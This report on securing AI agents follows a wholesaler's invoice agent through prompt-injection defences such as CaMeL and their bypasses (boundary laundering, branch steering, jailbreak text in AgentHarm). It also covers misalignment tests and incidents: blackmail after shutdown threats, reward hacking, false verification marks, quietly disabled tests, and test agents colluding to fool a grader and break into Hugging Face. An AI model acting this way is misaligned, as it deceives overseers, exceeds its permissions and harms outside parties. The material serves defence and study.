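Writing a good policy for the invoice agent is harder. A policy that accepted only untainted values would block every payment, because paying an invoice requires using the details in it. The wholesaler would need a finer policy, such as one that allows a payment if a member of staff has verified the account and the amount matches a purchase order, and sends all other payments to a clerk. Someone has to write these policies and keep them up to date, which CaMeL's designers count among its limitations.

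### What CaMeL blocks and what it costs

Later researchers have rerun CaMeL on AgentDojo. *SecureClaw* (2026) reports running an adapted version of CaMeL's code in all four settings. *AutoDojo* (2026) covers three settings with newly generated attacks. In *The LLMbda Calculus*, Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026) ran the banking tasks with CaMeL's policies off and then on.

| Test | Defence and model | Successful attacks | Ordinary tasks completed |
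|---|---|---|---|
| *SecureClaw*, four settings | CaMeL | 0 of 629 | 29 of 97 (29.9%) |
| *AutoDojo*, three settings | None, GPT-4o-mini | 52.4% | 66.7% |
| *AutoDojo*, three settings | CaMeL, GPT-4o-mini | 0.0% | 26.3% |
| *AutoDojo*, three settings | CaMeL, GPT-5.4-mini | 1.8% | 52.6% |
| Garby and colleagues, banking | CaMeL without policies, GPT-5.2 | 1 of 240 | 32 of 48 (66.7%) |
| Garby and colleagues, banking | CaMeL with policies, GPT-5.2 | 0 of 231 | 18 of 48 (37.5%) |

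CaMeL stopped nearly every attack in all three tests, including the generated ones. None of the twelve defences that Nasr and colleagues broke separates planning from reading as CaMeL does, so their results are not evidence against it. The *AutoDojo* run partly answers the question they left open, but it does not replace having a team of experts spend weeks attacking CaMeL.

Most of the protection in the banking test came from the fixed plan. Garby and colleagues found that in 97 of the 144 pairings of a task with an attack, the attack needed a tool call that would never appear in a plan for that task. The policies stopped very few further attacks and cut the number of completed tasks almost in half. An operator could reasonably start with the fixed plan alone and add policies only for the calls that move money or send data out.

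Even a fixed plan fails if the planner makes it too permissive. One banking task asks the agent to read a file and follow its instructions precisely. With policies off, the planner wrote a loop that could run any tool named in the file, so an attacker who wrote the file could choose which tools the agent ran.

A fixed plan also makes an agent less useful, even without policies. Peters-Gill and colleagues tested CaMeL without policies on AssetOpsBench, a set of industrial maintenance tasks for teams of agents. The share of tasks completed fell by 21.6 percentage points on average across five models, and by 13.4 points for the two strongest, Fable 5 and GPT-5.5. Most of the failures occurred because the agent had to commit to a plan too early. An ordinary agent can change its plan when it finds a credit note among the invoices, but a CaMeL agent can adapt only if its original plan allowed for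 credit notes.

This design takes extra work to set up because the planner has to write code that handles tool results it has never seen. The researchers first had to document the format of every tool's output, and a builder who skips this step will get worse results than the design allows.

### Gaps in CaMeL, and later designs

CaMeL's guarantee can fail when several agents work together. Peters-Gill and colleagues built a team of three agents, each protected by CaMeL, and asked it to send a summary of job applicants to a colleague on Slack. An instruction hidden in the applicant database had no effect on the agent that read the database or on the agent coordinating the work. But the coordinator put the summary into its request to the third agent, which treated the whole request as coming from its user. The third agent's planner added a step that emailed the applicants' data to an outsider.

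The researchers call this boundary laundering, and they prove that, under mild assumptions, it is possible in any such hierarchy with more than one agent and a tool that returns untrusted data. Their remedy, multi-CaMeL, sends instructions and data between agents through separate channels, and the interpreter rejects any instruction that depends on a tool's output. In the 949 attacked tasks, the average attack success rate across the five models was 12.9% without CaMeL, 0.2% with CaMeL on each agent, and 0.0% with multi-CaMeL. On AssetOpsBench, the extra protection lowered the task completion rate by another 3.2 percentage points on average. If the wholesaler splits its agent into a reader and a payer, it needs similar protection between them.

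Agents that work through a screen are harder to protect, because the planner cannot predict exactly what will appear on it. In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) had the planner write long programs with fallback branches, averaging about 41 tool calls and 40 branches each. The protected agent kept up to 57% of an unprotected agent's performance when allowed five attempts per task. Of 109 tasks that Claude Sonnet 4.5 had completed unprotected, the protected version completed 62 within five attempts but only 31 on the first. It used 1.88 times as many tokens (the units of text that models process and developers charge for) as the unprotected version.

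An attacker can still influence which branch the program takes, which Foerster and colleagues call branch steering. Nearly every plan for using the web includes a step for dismissing cookie notices. The researchers disguised an advertisement as a cookie notice, and the agent clicked it and went to the attacker's site, even though every action was in the approved plan. They also had another model check the screen, but altered images still got past it.

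Garby and colleagues found flaws in CaMeL's tracking. Its interpreter updates a variable's tags only when the program changes that variable, so a program can reveal a secret by leaving a variable unchanged. An injection can't make the planner write such a program, so this flaw is more a gap in the guarantee than a ready-made attack. They also found that CaMeL treats an untrusted value as trusted once a program inserts it into a longer piece of text, which is a more common operation.

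The agent Randori runs on an interpreter whose security properties were proved by computer. It tries out its plan in a simulated world before running it in the real one, and the planner may declare in advance that a specific untrusted value is acceptable for a specific purpose. With GPT-5.2, Randori completed 36 of 48 banking runs, twice as many as CaMeL with its policies on. Across three models, two of 1,296 attacks on Randori succeeded. Both were the same case, in which the user asked the agent to pay a bill described in a file and the attacker had replaced the file's contents.

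Other designs address different costs:

- *CaMeLoT* checks the plan before any tool runs. The wholesaler could require AG(new_account → A[¬submit_payment U call_confirmed]), which means that on every path through the plan, whenever an account is new, no payment happens until someone has confirmed the phone call. If a plan breaks the rule, the checker returns an example of how, and the planner tries again. Because the checker simplifies loops, it sometimes rejects a safe plan.
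- *SecureClaw* lets the agent keep choosing each step from the last result. It completed 59 of the 97 ordinary AgentDojo tasks, against 29 for CaMeL, and let through a small number of attacks.

Two proposals from mid-2025 take a broader approach. *LLM Agents Should Employ Security Principles* (Zhang, Su and colleagues, 2025) presents AgentSandbox, which separates a permanent agent that knows the user from temporary agents that deal with the outside world. Each temporary agent gets only the data its task requires and is deleted afterwards, so an injected instruction can't survive into the next task. A firewall with fixed rules checks all messages to and from outside services, and another filter checks the results before they reach the permanent agent. The paper reports fewer privacy leaks with little loss of usefulness. But the component that decides what data a task requires learns its policy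 from experience, so it doesn't offer the kind of guarantee that a fixed plan does.

*SAFEFLOW* (Li, Zou et al., 2025) gives every participant and every piece of information a numbered trust level, where a lower number means more trusted and more sensitive. An agent may act on information at its own level. It may read less trusted information but may act on it only after a verifier approves it, and it may not see more sensitive information. For example, a level 1 agent that makes payments could read a level 4 invoice but could not pay it until a verifier approved the invoice. SAFEFLOW also logs each step so that it can roll back after a failure.

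Li and colleagues report better safety and task completion than existing agents on their own benchmark, which includes 332 scenarios with deceptive screens and other threats. The defence depends heavily on the verifier, since anyone who fools it can raise the trust level of a false invoice. Agents can also earn a higher trust level by behaving well over time, which a patient attacker might exploit.

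### Human approval

Most of these designs ask a person to decide the cases they cannot settle. People do this poorly when they are asked often. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) reports that users approved 97% of the permission requests from its coding agent. Most requests were probably for safe commands, so the approval rate alone does not prove that users were careless.

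In a test reported by the website Hyrax, people reviewing an agent's commands stopped 143 of 1,053 dangerous ones (13.6%). They caught about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. An automatic classifier blocked 937 of the same commands (89%), and its performance did not decline over a session.

Anthropic has since made automatic review the default on most of its plans. The company has a commercial interest in the result, and the classifier is the kind of filter that Nasr and colleagues learned to bypass. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes another option, confining the agent to an isolated environment (sandboxing), as safe but laborious, because someone must configure each new capability.

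Waiting for approval also slows work down. According to Anthropic, business customers who adopted automatic review produce about 25% more code changes, although those customers may already have differed from the rest.

Users rejected 39% of the agent's plans, compared with 3% of individual requests. Some of those rejections surely had nothing to do with safety, but people seem to read a plan more carefully than they read each request in a long series. This favours designs like CaMeL, where a person can inspect the whole plan before anything runs. Tracking the flow of data also reduces how often the user must be asked, because the harness can allow an action without asking if no untrusted text has influenced it.

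Microsoft's red team wore reviewers down and, in agents where the model decides when to ask for approval, also manipulated the model into not asking. In several tests, a message from outside led to stolen data or access to further systems without anyone clicking anything after starting the agent.

Microsoft's advice follows from those failures. A fixed rule in the harness should decide when to ask. The harness should also write the request from the actual tool call, since a compromised agent can describe a fraud as a routine update, and should list the parts of a combined action separately. Operators should watch for unusual numbers or patterns of requests. And approval should become stricter as an action becomes harder to reverse and reaches more people or systems. The wholesaler might apply that last point as follows:

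| Action | Can the wholesaler undo it? | Reach | Approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Draft a question to a supplier | Yes, until someone sends it | One email | None |
| Pay a long-standing account the usual amount | Sometimes | One payment | None, up to a daily limit |
| Make the first payment to a new account | Often not | This payment and later ones | A clerk, after the phone call |
| Change many suppliers' accounts at once | The register, but not payments already made | All those suppliers | Two people |

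Listing the parts of an action separately gives reviewers more to read, which worsens their fatigue. The scheme works only if the operator removes enough requests from the top rows that reviewers still have attention for the bottom rows.

### Attack or design flaw

Security engineers disagree about how far to rely on the model itself. Some argue that a model cannot reliably tell data from instructions, so prompt injection is a design flaw that builders must contain. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection*, advice from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre in December 2025, calls LLMs "inherently confusable". It advises designers to assume that an attacker could gain direct use of the agent's tools, and to rely mainly on safeguards outside the model that limit what the system can do.

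Prompt injection resembles SQL injection, an older attack in which someone types a database command into a form and the database runs it. Both attacks pass off data as instructions. But according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK NCSC Raises Alarms Over Prompt Injection Attacks*, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre warns against treating them alike, because prompt injection may never be completely fixed. *Clawed and Dangerous* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a review of 50 papers, similarly concludes that the model's own resistance to attacks helps, but the decisive controls are in the system's architecture. Of those papers, 37 were preprints, and the review found little research on how such controls work in daily operation.

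The opposing view is that training keeps lowering attack success rates, and that strict separation gives up too much of what makes an agent useful. Supporters of separation acknowledge this trade-off. Willison (2025), in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, welcomes a set of designs whose authors say the designs deliberately prevent agents from "solving arbitrary tasks". A business that bought an agent to handle any incoming email may not want that restriction.

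The adaptive tests are the best evidence for containment. Defences that depended on a model's judgement looked nearly perfect until they faced adaptive attacks. A trained attacker still succeeded against Fable 5.1, one of the newest models, in most of its coding scenarios. Peters-Gill and colleagues warn that GPT-5.5's score of zero does not show immunity, because stronger attacks might have succeeded. CaMeL's fixed plan, by contrast, does not depend on how persuasive the attacker's text is.

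The evidence for training is that models have made large gains against the same attacks. With GPT-5.5, no attacks in that benchmark succeeded even without CaMeL, so adding CaMeL prevented none and still reduced the number of completed tasks. An operator may lose more to a rigid plan than to injection if its agent's work is easily reversible and its attackers are mostly opportunists. But separation appears to sacrifice fewer tasks as models get better at planning, so the same progress that strengthens the case for training also makes containment more practical.

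Like any other gap, vulnerability to injection is also a design flaw if it can do harm when nobody is attacking. For example, a supplier might forward an old email thread in which one colleague tells another to cancel an order, and the agent might cancel it. A tester can check for this by planting harmless instructions meant for someone else. Even if the agent follows only carefully crafted text, the builder still decides how much damage that text can do.

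Neither approach reliably stops the attack that matters most to the wholesaler, a plausible bill with false payment details. The two attacks that got past Randori replaced one plausible bill with another, and CaMeL is not designed to prevent this kind of attack. An agent may legitimately rely on a document to learn whom to pay, but that information can be false. A better-trained model might notice something odd, and a strict policy could block all such payments, but somebody has to phone the number already on file to find out whether a supplier has really changed banks.

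## Testing for misalignment and correcting it

A requirement to phone the supplier protects the wholesaler only if the agent doesn't record calls that nobody made. The bookkeeper's case involved a clear rule and no attacker, so a test with hostile or ambiguous invoices would not have revealed the agent's false verification. A test for misalignment has to give the agent a reason to break a rule it has understood and measure how often it does.

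### Two ways training goes wrong

Developers train agents partly through reinforcement learning. The model attempts many tasks, a grader (usually a program or another model) scores each attempt, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely.

In specification gaming, the grader rewards something the developer did not want. OpenAI gives an example in its August 2026 technical report on a break-in by its own agents. During training, an agent had to recreate a software library without seeing the original code. It was supposed to send inputs to a hidden copy and compare the outputs, but it found a way to read the hidden copy and submitted that code. Because the code matched, the agent received its reward, and training reinforced the behavior.

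Goal misgeneralisation can happen even if the grader makes no mistakes. The model learns an aim that produces the right behaviour on the training tasks but differs from the one the developer intended, and the difference appears only in new circumstances. The same report contains a probable example. OpenAI trains its models to divide work among several agents and gives them an official messaging tool. Some agents then left notes on shared infrastructure for agents working on other tasks, even when the tool was switched off. OpenAI thinks this began as generalisation from training with the tool. The company wanted models to cooperate when somebody had set them up to do so, but they apparently learned to cooperate with any agent they came across. Training later reinforced the improvised notes as well, so the example is not purely one of misgeneralisation.

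A developer can correct specification gaming by fixing the grader. But to correct goal misgeneralisation, the developer has to add training tasks in which the intended goal conflicts with the learned one, such as a task where an unknown agent offers help that the instructions forbid.

Either fault could explain the false verification. The developer may have rewarded finished paperwork without checking whether the agent had done the steps it reported. Or every new account in training may have been genuine, so that marking an account as verified always led to the same result as actually verifying it. The wholesaler can't tell from the agent's behaviour which fault is responsible, but it can test for the behaviour without knowing the cause.

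### Tempting the invoice agent

A test for misalignment has six steps:

1. Offer the agent a shortcut, or put its task in conflict with a rule.
2. Remove attackers and ambiguous instructions.
3. Check that the model has the facts it needs.
4. Prepare a control version without the temptation.
5. Vary the wording and repeat the runs.
6. Score what the agent did from records it cannot edit.

A test of the invoice agent could use a deadline as the temptation. The tester puts an invoice with a new account into the mailbox, tells the agent to clear the day's work by five o'clock, and supplies a call log with no entry for that supplier. The instructions say that an unverified invoice must wait until the next day, so the agent has a permitted alternative to paying it. The control version has no deadline. In a separate run, the tester shows the model the same material and asks whether anyone has phoned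 the supplier.

| What the tester sees | Likely source |
|---|---|
| The model often says that someone has phoned | A mistake, or a log that is hard to read |
| False marks stop once the instructions are explicit | An unclear instruction |
| False marks continue with clear instructions and known facts, mostly under the deadline | Misalignment |
| False marks are just as common without the deadline | Unclear, since the deadline is not the cause |

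Clear instructions can greatly change how often models cheat. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) tested 22 models on 23 cybersecurity tasks under three prompts. The cheating rate fell from 33.0% with the ordinary prompt to 8.5% with the strictest, which listed the forbidden behaviours and warned that cheating meant automatic failure. Eight models still passed tasks by cheating, and four cheated more when told not to.

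The remaining 8.5% is good evidence of misalignment, because those models had been given the rule. The cheating that disappeared is harder to classify. Some models may have interpreted the task as allowing them to look up a solution, while others may have recognized that this defeated the purpose and stopped only when the prompt mentioned a penalty. The 1,518 runs amount to one per combination of model, task and prompt, so the results for individual models are rough.

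The agent's own account is poor evidence of whether it cheated. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the UK's AI Security Institute caught all five models it tested cheating on cybersecurity tasks, and that most would not admit it when asked. Reading the transcripts works better but can miss cases. NIST reviewed old test runs this way and warns that its counts are only what its current tool detected and should not be treated as a model's true rate of cheating.

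A more reliable method is to plant a shortcut in the task and check whether the agent takes it. The tasks in *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) contain planted loopholes, and a program can detect when an agent uses one. The invoice test works the same way, because the tester knows that nobody has phoned, so any verification mark must be false. This method can't detect the use of loopholes the tester has not thought of, so somebody should still read a sample of the transcripts.

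### From blackmail to office work

Anthropic's 2025 study of agentic misalignment, by Lynch, Wright and colleagues, made this kind of test widely known. In its best-known scenario, an agent reading a company's email learned that an executive planned to shut it down and was having an affair. Models from several developers threatened to expose the affair. The study showed that a model could choose to do harm without being asked to. But it used only three scenarios, and the models it tested are now old.

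Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *AM-BENCH*, criticise those scenarios as contrived and lacking in variety. They wrote 35 of their own, set in seven industries such as finance, healthcare and law. Each gives an agent simulated tools and a few ordinary office tasks. While working on the tasks, the agent comes across a threat, such as a planned shutdown or the loss of its data access, and an opportunity to respond to it improperly. The scenarios never point out the threat or the opportunity directly, and they omit the earlier study's time pressure.

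The researchers ran each scenario 25 times on each of ten models, and another model judged the results. They then removed the threat, the opportunity or both. The table gives the share of misaligned responses for seven of the ten models.

| Model | Threat and opportunity | Threat only | Opportunity only | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 62.1% | 34.9% | 34.5% | 0.3% |
| Grok 4.20 | 36.3% | 9.5% | 31.2% | 1.3% |
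| GPT-5.4 nano | 18.5% | 5.0% | 20.2% | 0.8% |
| GPT-5.4 | 12.5% | 2.3% | 8.9% | 0.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 7.0% | 0.7% | 1.9% | 0.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 4.2% | 3.8% | 2.9% | 0.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.2% | 0.4% | 0.4% | 0.0% |

For Grok 4.20, removing the opportunity helped much more than removing the threat. This is useful to operators, who can take away a permission more easily than they can keep an agent from ever reading bad news. The ranking is already out of date, since several of the developers have released newer models.

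Some of the responses counted as misaligned may be mistakes. Zhang and colleagues also judged whether each agent's written reasoning identified the threat, the opportunity and the wrongness of acting on it, and included a justification. Gemini 3 Flash met all four conditions in only 30% of responses but misbehaved in 54.6%, so at least about a quarter of its responses were harmful without meeting all four. The researchers point out that a model that understands the situation and does harm anyway has a different fault from one that never understood it. But a model can also understand something without writing it down, so the rate of true misalignment lies somewhere between the two figures.

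The judge also introduced errors. Its judgments agreed fairly well with a human expert's (a kappa of 0.79), but it often classified neutral phrases as malicious.

*The Shadow Self* tests for "intrinsic" misalignment, in which a working agent takes a risky action although everything it has read is harmless. Some of its scenarios leave out even the threat of shutdown. An LLM expanded templates into detailed scenarios with background, tools and memory, and another LLM judged the agents' reasoning and actions. In one example, a nurse at an overwhelmed hospital is waiting for the agent to summarise patients' records. To save time, the agent proposes sending the records to an outside server.

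The benchmark tested 21 agents and found such behaviour to be common across models, at rates that varied with motive, type of risk and model size. Detailed scenarios provoked more of it than sparse ones. Safety instructions in the prompt and separate guardrail software were unstable or ineffective remedies.

The hospital example also shows how hard it is to rule out a design flaw. The scenario's short description has no rule against outside servers, and the agent has a tool for uploading to one, so a builder could reasonably blame the tool. Adding the sentence "patient records must not leave the hospital" and running the scenario again would help to show whether the design was at fault.

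### Cheating on ordinary tasks

The newest models have faced a simpler test that involves no threats. In December 2026, Gray Swan published rates of reward hacking, which means passing a task's checks without doing what the task was for. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* defines the rate as the share of runs in which the agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the scenarios take place in 11 environments and that the firm ran each variant five times. The figures for the two Claude models and Grok 4.7 come from the Ukrainian news site InternetUA (2026).

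| Model | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

The gap between the top and bottom of the table is far too large to be an artifact of the test. Smaller gaps are weaker evidence of a real difference, and an average doesn't show how the cheating is distributed across scenarios. A rate of about 4% could come from a model that cheats occasionally in every scenario, or from one that always cheats in one scenario out of 25. The second model would be safe for most operators but useless to any whose work resembles that scenario.

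Gray Swan also counts as misalignment some behaviour that might have another cause. In one case that Faisal describes, an agent had to free up space in a shared store of software components. It deleted a large file that another team was still using and finished without filing a report. This is misalignment if the agent could see that the file was in use. Otherwise, the deletion was a mistake, like the damage in *OSGuard*, and the remedy would be to give the agent better information.

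An agent that rarely cheats when working alone may cheat more often in a group. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking in AI Agent Swarms*, ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents on six models. The agents saw a shared record of their teammates' work. Of those that saw a cheat marked as accepted, 94% cheated too, including agents that rarely did so alone. Marking the cheat as rejected did little to stop this, and most agents still copied it. The effect carried over to new problems, where the cheating rate was 70% among agents that had earlier seen an accepted cheat and 32% among those that had seen an empty record. An operator with a team of agents should therefore test the team as well as each agent.

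### Are the scenarios too contrived?

Critics object that these tests measure the scenario more than the model. Researchers have to invent the affair, the planned shutdown or the loophole, and a cleverer scenario will produce a higher rate of misaligned behaviour. Some test results support this objection. In AM-Bench, misaligned behaviour almost vanished when the researchers removed both the threat and the opportunity. In *The Shadow Self*, rates depended strongly on the persona the prompt gave the agent and on whether the prompt presented the situation as real. A model that recognises a test may also behave better or worse than it would in real use.

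The best evidence that agents misbehave outside staged tests comes from *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, which examined 8,600 sessions in which people used coding agents for real work. About 2% contained severe attempts to evade monitoring, and about 2% contained severe misrepresentation of success. Some agents added code to the main version of a project without permission or falsely claimed that a reviewing agent had approved it. Others reasoned that they should not disable a test and then quietly disabled it. The risk in any one session is low, but a company that runs a thousand sessions a week could expect about twenty with each problem.

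Collections of incidents show the range of misaligned behaviour but not how often it occurs. *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, kept by METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, lists 44 cases in which agents clearly acted against their user's intention. In 25 of them the agent exceeded its task and tried to conceal something. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* has 3,607 reports from public posts, which an LLM sorted and nobody has verified. The largest category, at 43.4%, is overeagerness, which can result from vague instructions as well as from misalignment. Of all the reports, 3.4% are rated severe and 40.7% negligible.

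These records support some tests better than others. Agents make false reports and disable tests in ordinary work, so a test that tempts an agent to skip a check is realistic. The records give less support to blackmail tests, where a high rate shows mainly what a model could do under unusual pressure. The objection that a scenario is contrived is much weaker when two models face the same one, because its peculiarities affect both. Contrived tests can therefore help the wholesaler choose a model, but they can't predict how many false verifications it will have next year.

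### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing damaged an outside company. OpenAI was using the ExploitGym benchmark to measure how well its models could exploit weaknesses in software. Each agent had to break into a target program through one specified weakness and retrieve a piece of data as proof. OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents in parallel and intended to isolate them from one another and from the internet.

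The main outside account is *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). For it, two investigators from METR and one from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI with access to about 1,300 transcripts, including the agents' written reasoning. They found that roughly 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an improvised message board. About 700 of them went on to attack Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. About 95% of the agents involved ran on an internal research model that OpenAI did not intend to release, and the rest ran on the publicly available GPT-5.6 Sol.

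Between July 11 and July 13 the agents compromised parts of Hugging Face's live systems and, according to OpenAI, downloaded four private code repositories. OpenAI noticed suspicious activity on July 19 and disclosed its role two days later.

The two reports differ on the motive. OpenAI describes agents looking for solutions online. Wijk and colleagues found that the agents could already produce the required data within hours of setting up the board. But the agents expected a grader to read their transcripts and reject improperly obtained answers, so they looked for information that would help them fool it. OpenAI had not switched on any such check. Wijk and colleagues used AI tools to classify 100 agents that joined the attack at its busiest time. About 60% focused mainly on the grader, and about 30% sought solutions or other agents' records.

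### What the test contributed

OpenAI's test made the attack much more likely in several ways. Some of its tasks were impossible because the specified weakness did not allow a break-in. The benchmark's creators estimate that this is true of 30 to 40% of tasks. OpenAI found that its models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to be discussed as a solved one.

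OpenAI also let some of the agents reason for far longer than its products allow, and agents that could reason for longer were more likely to join the board. The company had switched off the safeguards that normally block dangerous cybersecurity work because it wanted to measure what the models could do without them. The agents could leave messages on a service that many of them shared.

OpenAI's staff had several chances to intervene. An alert on June 27 led them to an earlier message board, but on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the run. Heavy traffic from agents brought down the shared service on July 4. OpenAI repaired the weakness it knew about and resumed testing on July 7, before its incident managers understood that agents were communicating. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) counts these among the warning signs the company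 missed or failed to act on.

Impossible tasks and an unmonitored shared service are design flaws in the test and its supervision. They can cause trouble even if no agent is misaligned. For example, agents might overload the service by retrying the same impossible task for days.

### What the agents chose

The transcripts contradict an early account in Fortune (2026), which suggested that the agents may not have regarded their work as cheating. One agent wrote that the user "only authorizes target server". Another acknowledged that the attack was outside the intended scope, then wrote "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." Wijk and colleagues report that the instructions clearly limited each agent to the specified weakness, though OpenAI has not published the prompt (Forlini, 2026).

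A few agents held back. One recognised the activity as malicious and declined to take part. Another wanted to email the owner of a private dataset and asked the board for permission, but dropped the idea when a third agent objected that this would be social engineering. So the models could apply an ethical rule when they raised one, but they rarely let it stop them. Across all the transcripts, between three and six agents considered alerting a human, but none did.

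More than 90% of the 533 agents that were already established on the board joined the attack. These agents had already spent hours working on ways to cheat, so the rate may not apply to agents in general. The result fits Vaid's finding that agents imitate cheating they have seen. Many of the agents also put the group ahead of their own task, and some deliberately risked failing it to gather information for the others.

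At least a fifth of the agents in the transcripts showed an interest in falsifying the record of their own actions. Their aim was to deceive the automated grader, and the investigators found only rare, weak signs of reasoning about how to avoid detection by humans. This is somewhat reassuring, but the investigators had too much material to read themselves and relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved, to analyse it. They warn that it tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agent it was reviewing, and that they cannot rule out deliberate deception.

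The incident was both misalignment and a design flaw under the four questions for sorting a failure. The agents had enough information to recognise that the attack went against their developer's intent. The design contributed because the impossible tasks gave them a reason to look for another way and the shared service made one available. OpenAI also attributes the incident to a combination of impossible tasks, persistent models and messages from other agents.

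Most of the later fixes were design changes. OpenAI's plan covers security, monitoring, alignment and incident response, and only the alignment part changes the models. The security measures include stricter isolation, fewer network connections and a quick way to shut down a test. The company also extended its monitoring of agents' written reasoning and aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of a concerning sign. It says this system would have raised an alarm more than a day before the break-in.

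OpenAI also built a new test of how often a model tries to compromise infrastructure during ExploitGym. With the instructions and harness from its commercial products, the rate could fall by a factor of more than 100. The result is preliminary, but it is strong evidence that the instructions and harness affect how a model behaves. However, the prompt given to the agents in July already forbade what they did, so the model still tends to disregard such limits when it runs without the stronger harness.

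### Correcting the model and limiting the damage

The most direct remedy is to stop rewarding the unwanted behaviour. OpenAI found that cheating had increased over the training runs behind its research model, as had attempts to probe the surrounding systems, which sometimes earned a reward. A developer can close the loophole, correct the grader, and either remove broken tasks or reward the agent for reporting that a task is impossible. This takes a lot of work at the scale of modern training. It is also hard to distinguish cheating from acceptable shortcuts, because users sometimes want the agent to find an unexpected shortcut.

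Early correction matters because cheating may spread beyond the tasks where the model learned it. InternetUA mentions an Anthropic study from August 2026 in which models that had learned to cheat during training later misbehaved more seriously.

Developers should be careful about penalising a model's written reasoning, because doing so may only make shortcuts harder to find. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Google, October 2026) reports that such a penalty reduced how often a model mentioned taking shortcuts. This does not show that the model took fewer, because it could also have avoided the penalty by taking shortcuts without writing about them.

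The Hugging Face investigation shows how such a penalty could deprive investigators of evidence. OpenAI tries to avoid training on written reasoning, and its agents wrote very explicitly in their reasoning about what they were doing and why. Without that record, the investigators could hardly have established that the agents knew the attack was out of scope.

Developers have to retrain a model that has already learned to cheat, and retraining can apparently reduce misalignment a lot. In AM-Bench, the rate of misaligned responses fell from 7.0% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 0.2% for Sonnet 4.6, and from 12.5% for GPT-5.4 to 4.2% for GPT-5.5. Better alignment training probably explains these drops, but the new versions also differ in other ways. Developers should test the retrained model on temptations not used in the training, because it may have learned only to recognise the old ones.

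If the fault is serious and nobody can correct it quickly, the developer can withhold the model. After the incident, OpenAI deactivated and encrypted its research model and cut off researchers' access to it. This prevents the model from causing further harm but makes the cause harder to find. Wijk and colleagues could not run the model to see how it would have behaved in other circumstances.

Of these measures, an operator can only choose another model. It can also make the rules more explicit, which greatly reduced cheating in Kouremetis' experiment but did not end it. Limiting access is more dependable because it works whatever the model has learned. If only staff can mark accounts as verified, a false note by the agent releases no money. If several agents share the work, the operator should also remove rejected shortcuts from their common records, since Vaid's results suggest that labelling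 them "rejected" will not stop other agents from copying them.

Limiting the agent's access leaves a clerk to do work the agent used to do, and it prevents only the actions that somebody thought to restrict. A model that falsifies phone calls may also falsely report other things, such as having compared an invoice with the delivery note. When a test finds one false report, the wholesaler should check the agent's other reports against independent records before relying on them.

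## Detecting and limiting malicious use

An agent can help someone steal even if it never invents a phone call. The invoice agent did so when it correctly carried out the request of the clerk who was stealing. A more obedient agent would also have carried out the request, and a more capable one might have done so faster.

The wholesaler controls the harness the clerk works in, so it can limit what he does through the agent. But a criminal who rents a model and builds his own agent is its user, operator and builder at once. The people he harms have no part in that system, so they can't tighten the agent's permissions or read its logs. Only the model's developer and the victim can still stop him. The developer trains the model and may control access to it, and the victim can protect its own computers and accounts.

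### How harmful users get help

Some users simply ask. Many older models refused a harmful request in a chat window but carried it out once they had tools.

Other malicious users lie about their reasons. For example, a user may claim to have a company's permission to test its security. Honest testers who do have permission make the same requests, and the model usually has no way to check whether the claim is true.

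A harmful task can also reach the agent in pieces. *Measuring Harmfulness of Computer-Using Agents* (Tian, Zhang et al., 2025) describes an agent that copies pictures from one folder to another. The commands look like a backup, but the user wanted the copies made secretly so that somebody could smuggle them out later. A monitor given the agent's reasoning detected the theft, while one given only the commands did not.

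Finally, a user can avoid the developer's safeguards altogether by using an open-weight model, which anyone can download, alter and run on their own machines. The developer then cannot see the user's requests or cut off their access.

### Scoring what the agent does

A test for malicious use has to measure more than refusals. *AgentHarm* (Andriushchenko, Souly and colleagues, 2024) has 110 openly malicious tasks in 11 categories, including fraud, cybercrime and harassment, expanded to 440 by varying the detail and adding hints. The agents use simulated tools, such as an email program that sends nothing. In one task, the user wants a forged passport. Fixed rules check whether the agent called the right tools in the right order and wrote to the right address, and a model judges only whether the email asks for the passport. An agent that completes part of a harmful task gets partial credit.

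Each harmful task is paired with a similar harmless one, such as reporting a lost passport to a consulate. Comparing the two helps show whether an agent that didn't complete the harmful task refused or was unable to do it.

Mistral Large 2 refused 1.1% of the requests and had a harm score of 82.2%. Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused 85.2% and scored 13.5%. Adding a reusable jailbreak text, originally written for chatbots, cut Claude's refusals to 16.7% and raised its harm score to 68.7%. Claude remained just as capable with the jailbreak, scoring about 82% both on the harmful tasks it no longer refused and on harmless versions of the tasks. Newer models have replaced these, so the scores are mainly of historical interest.

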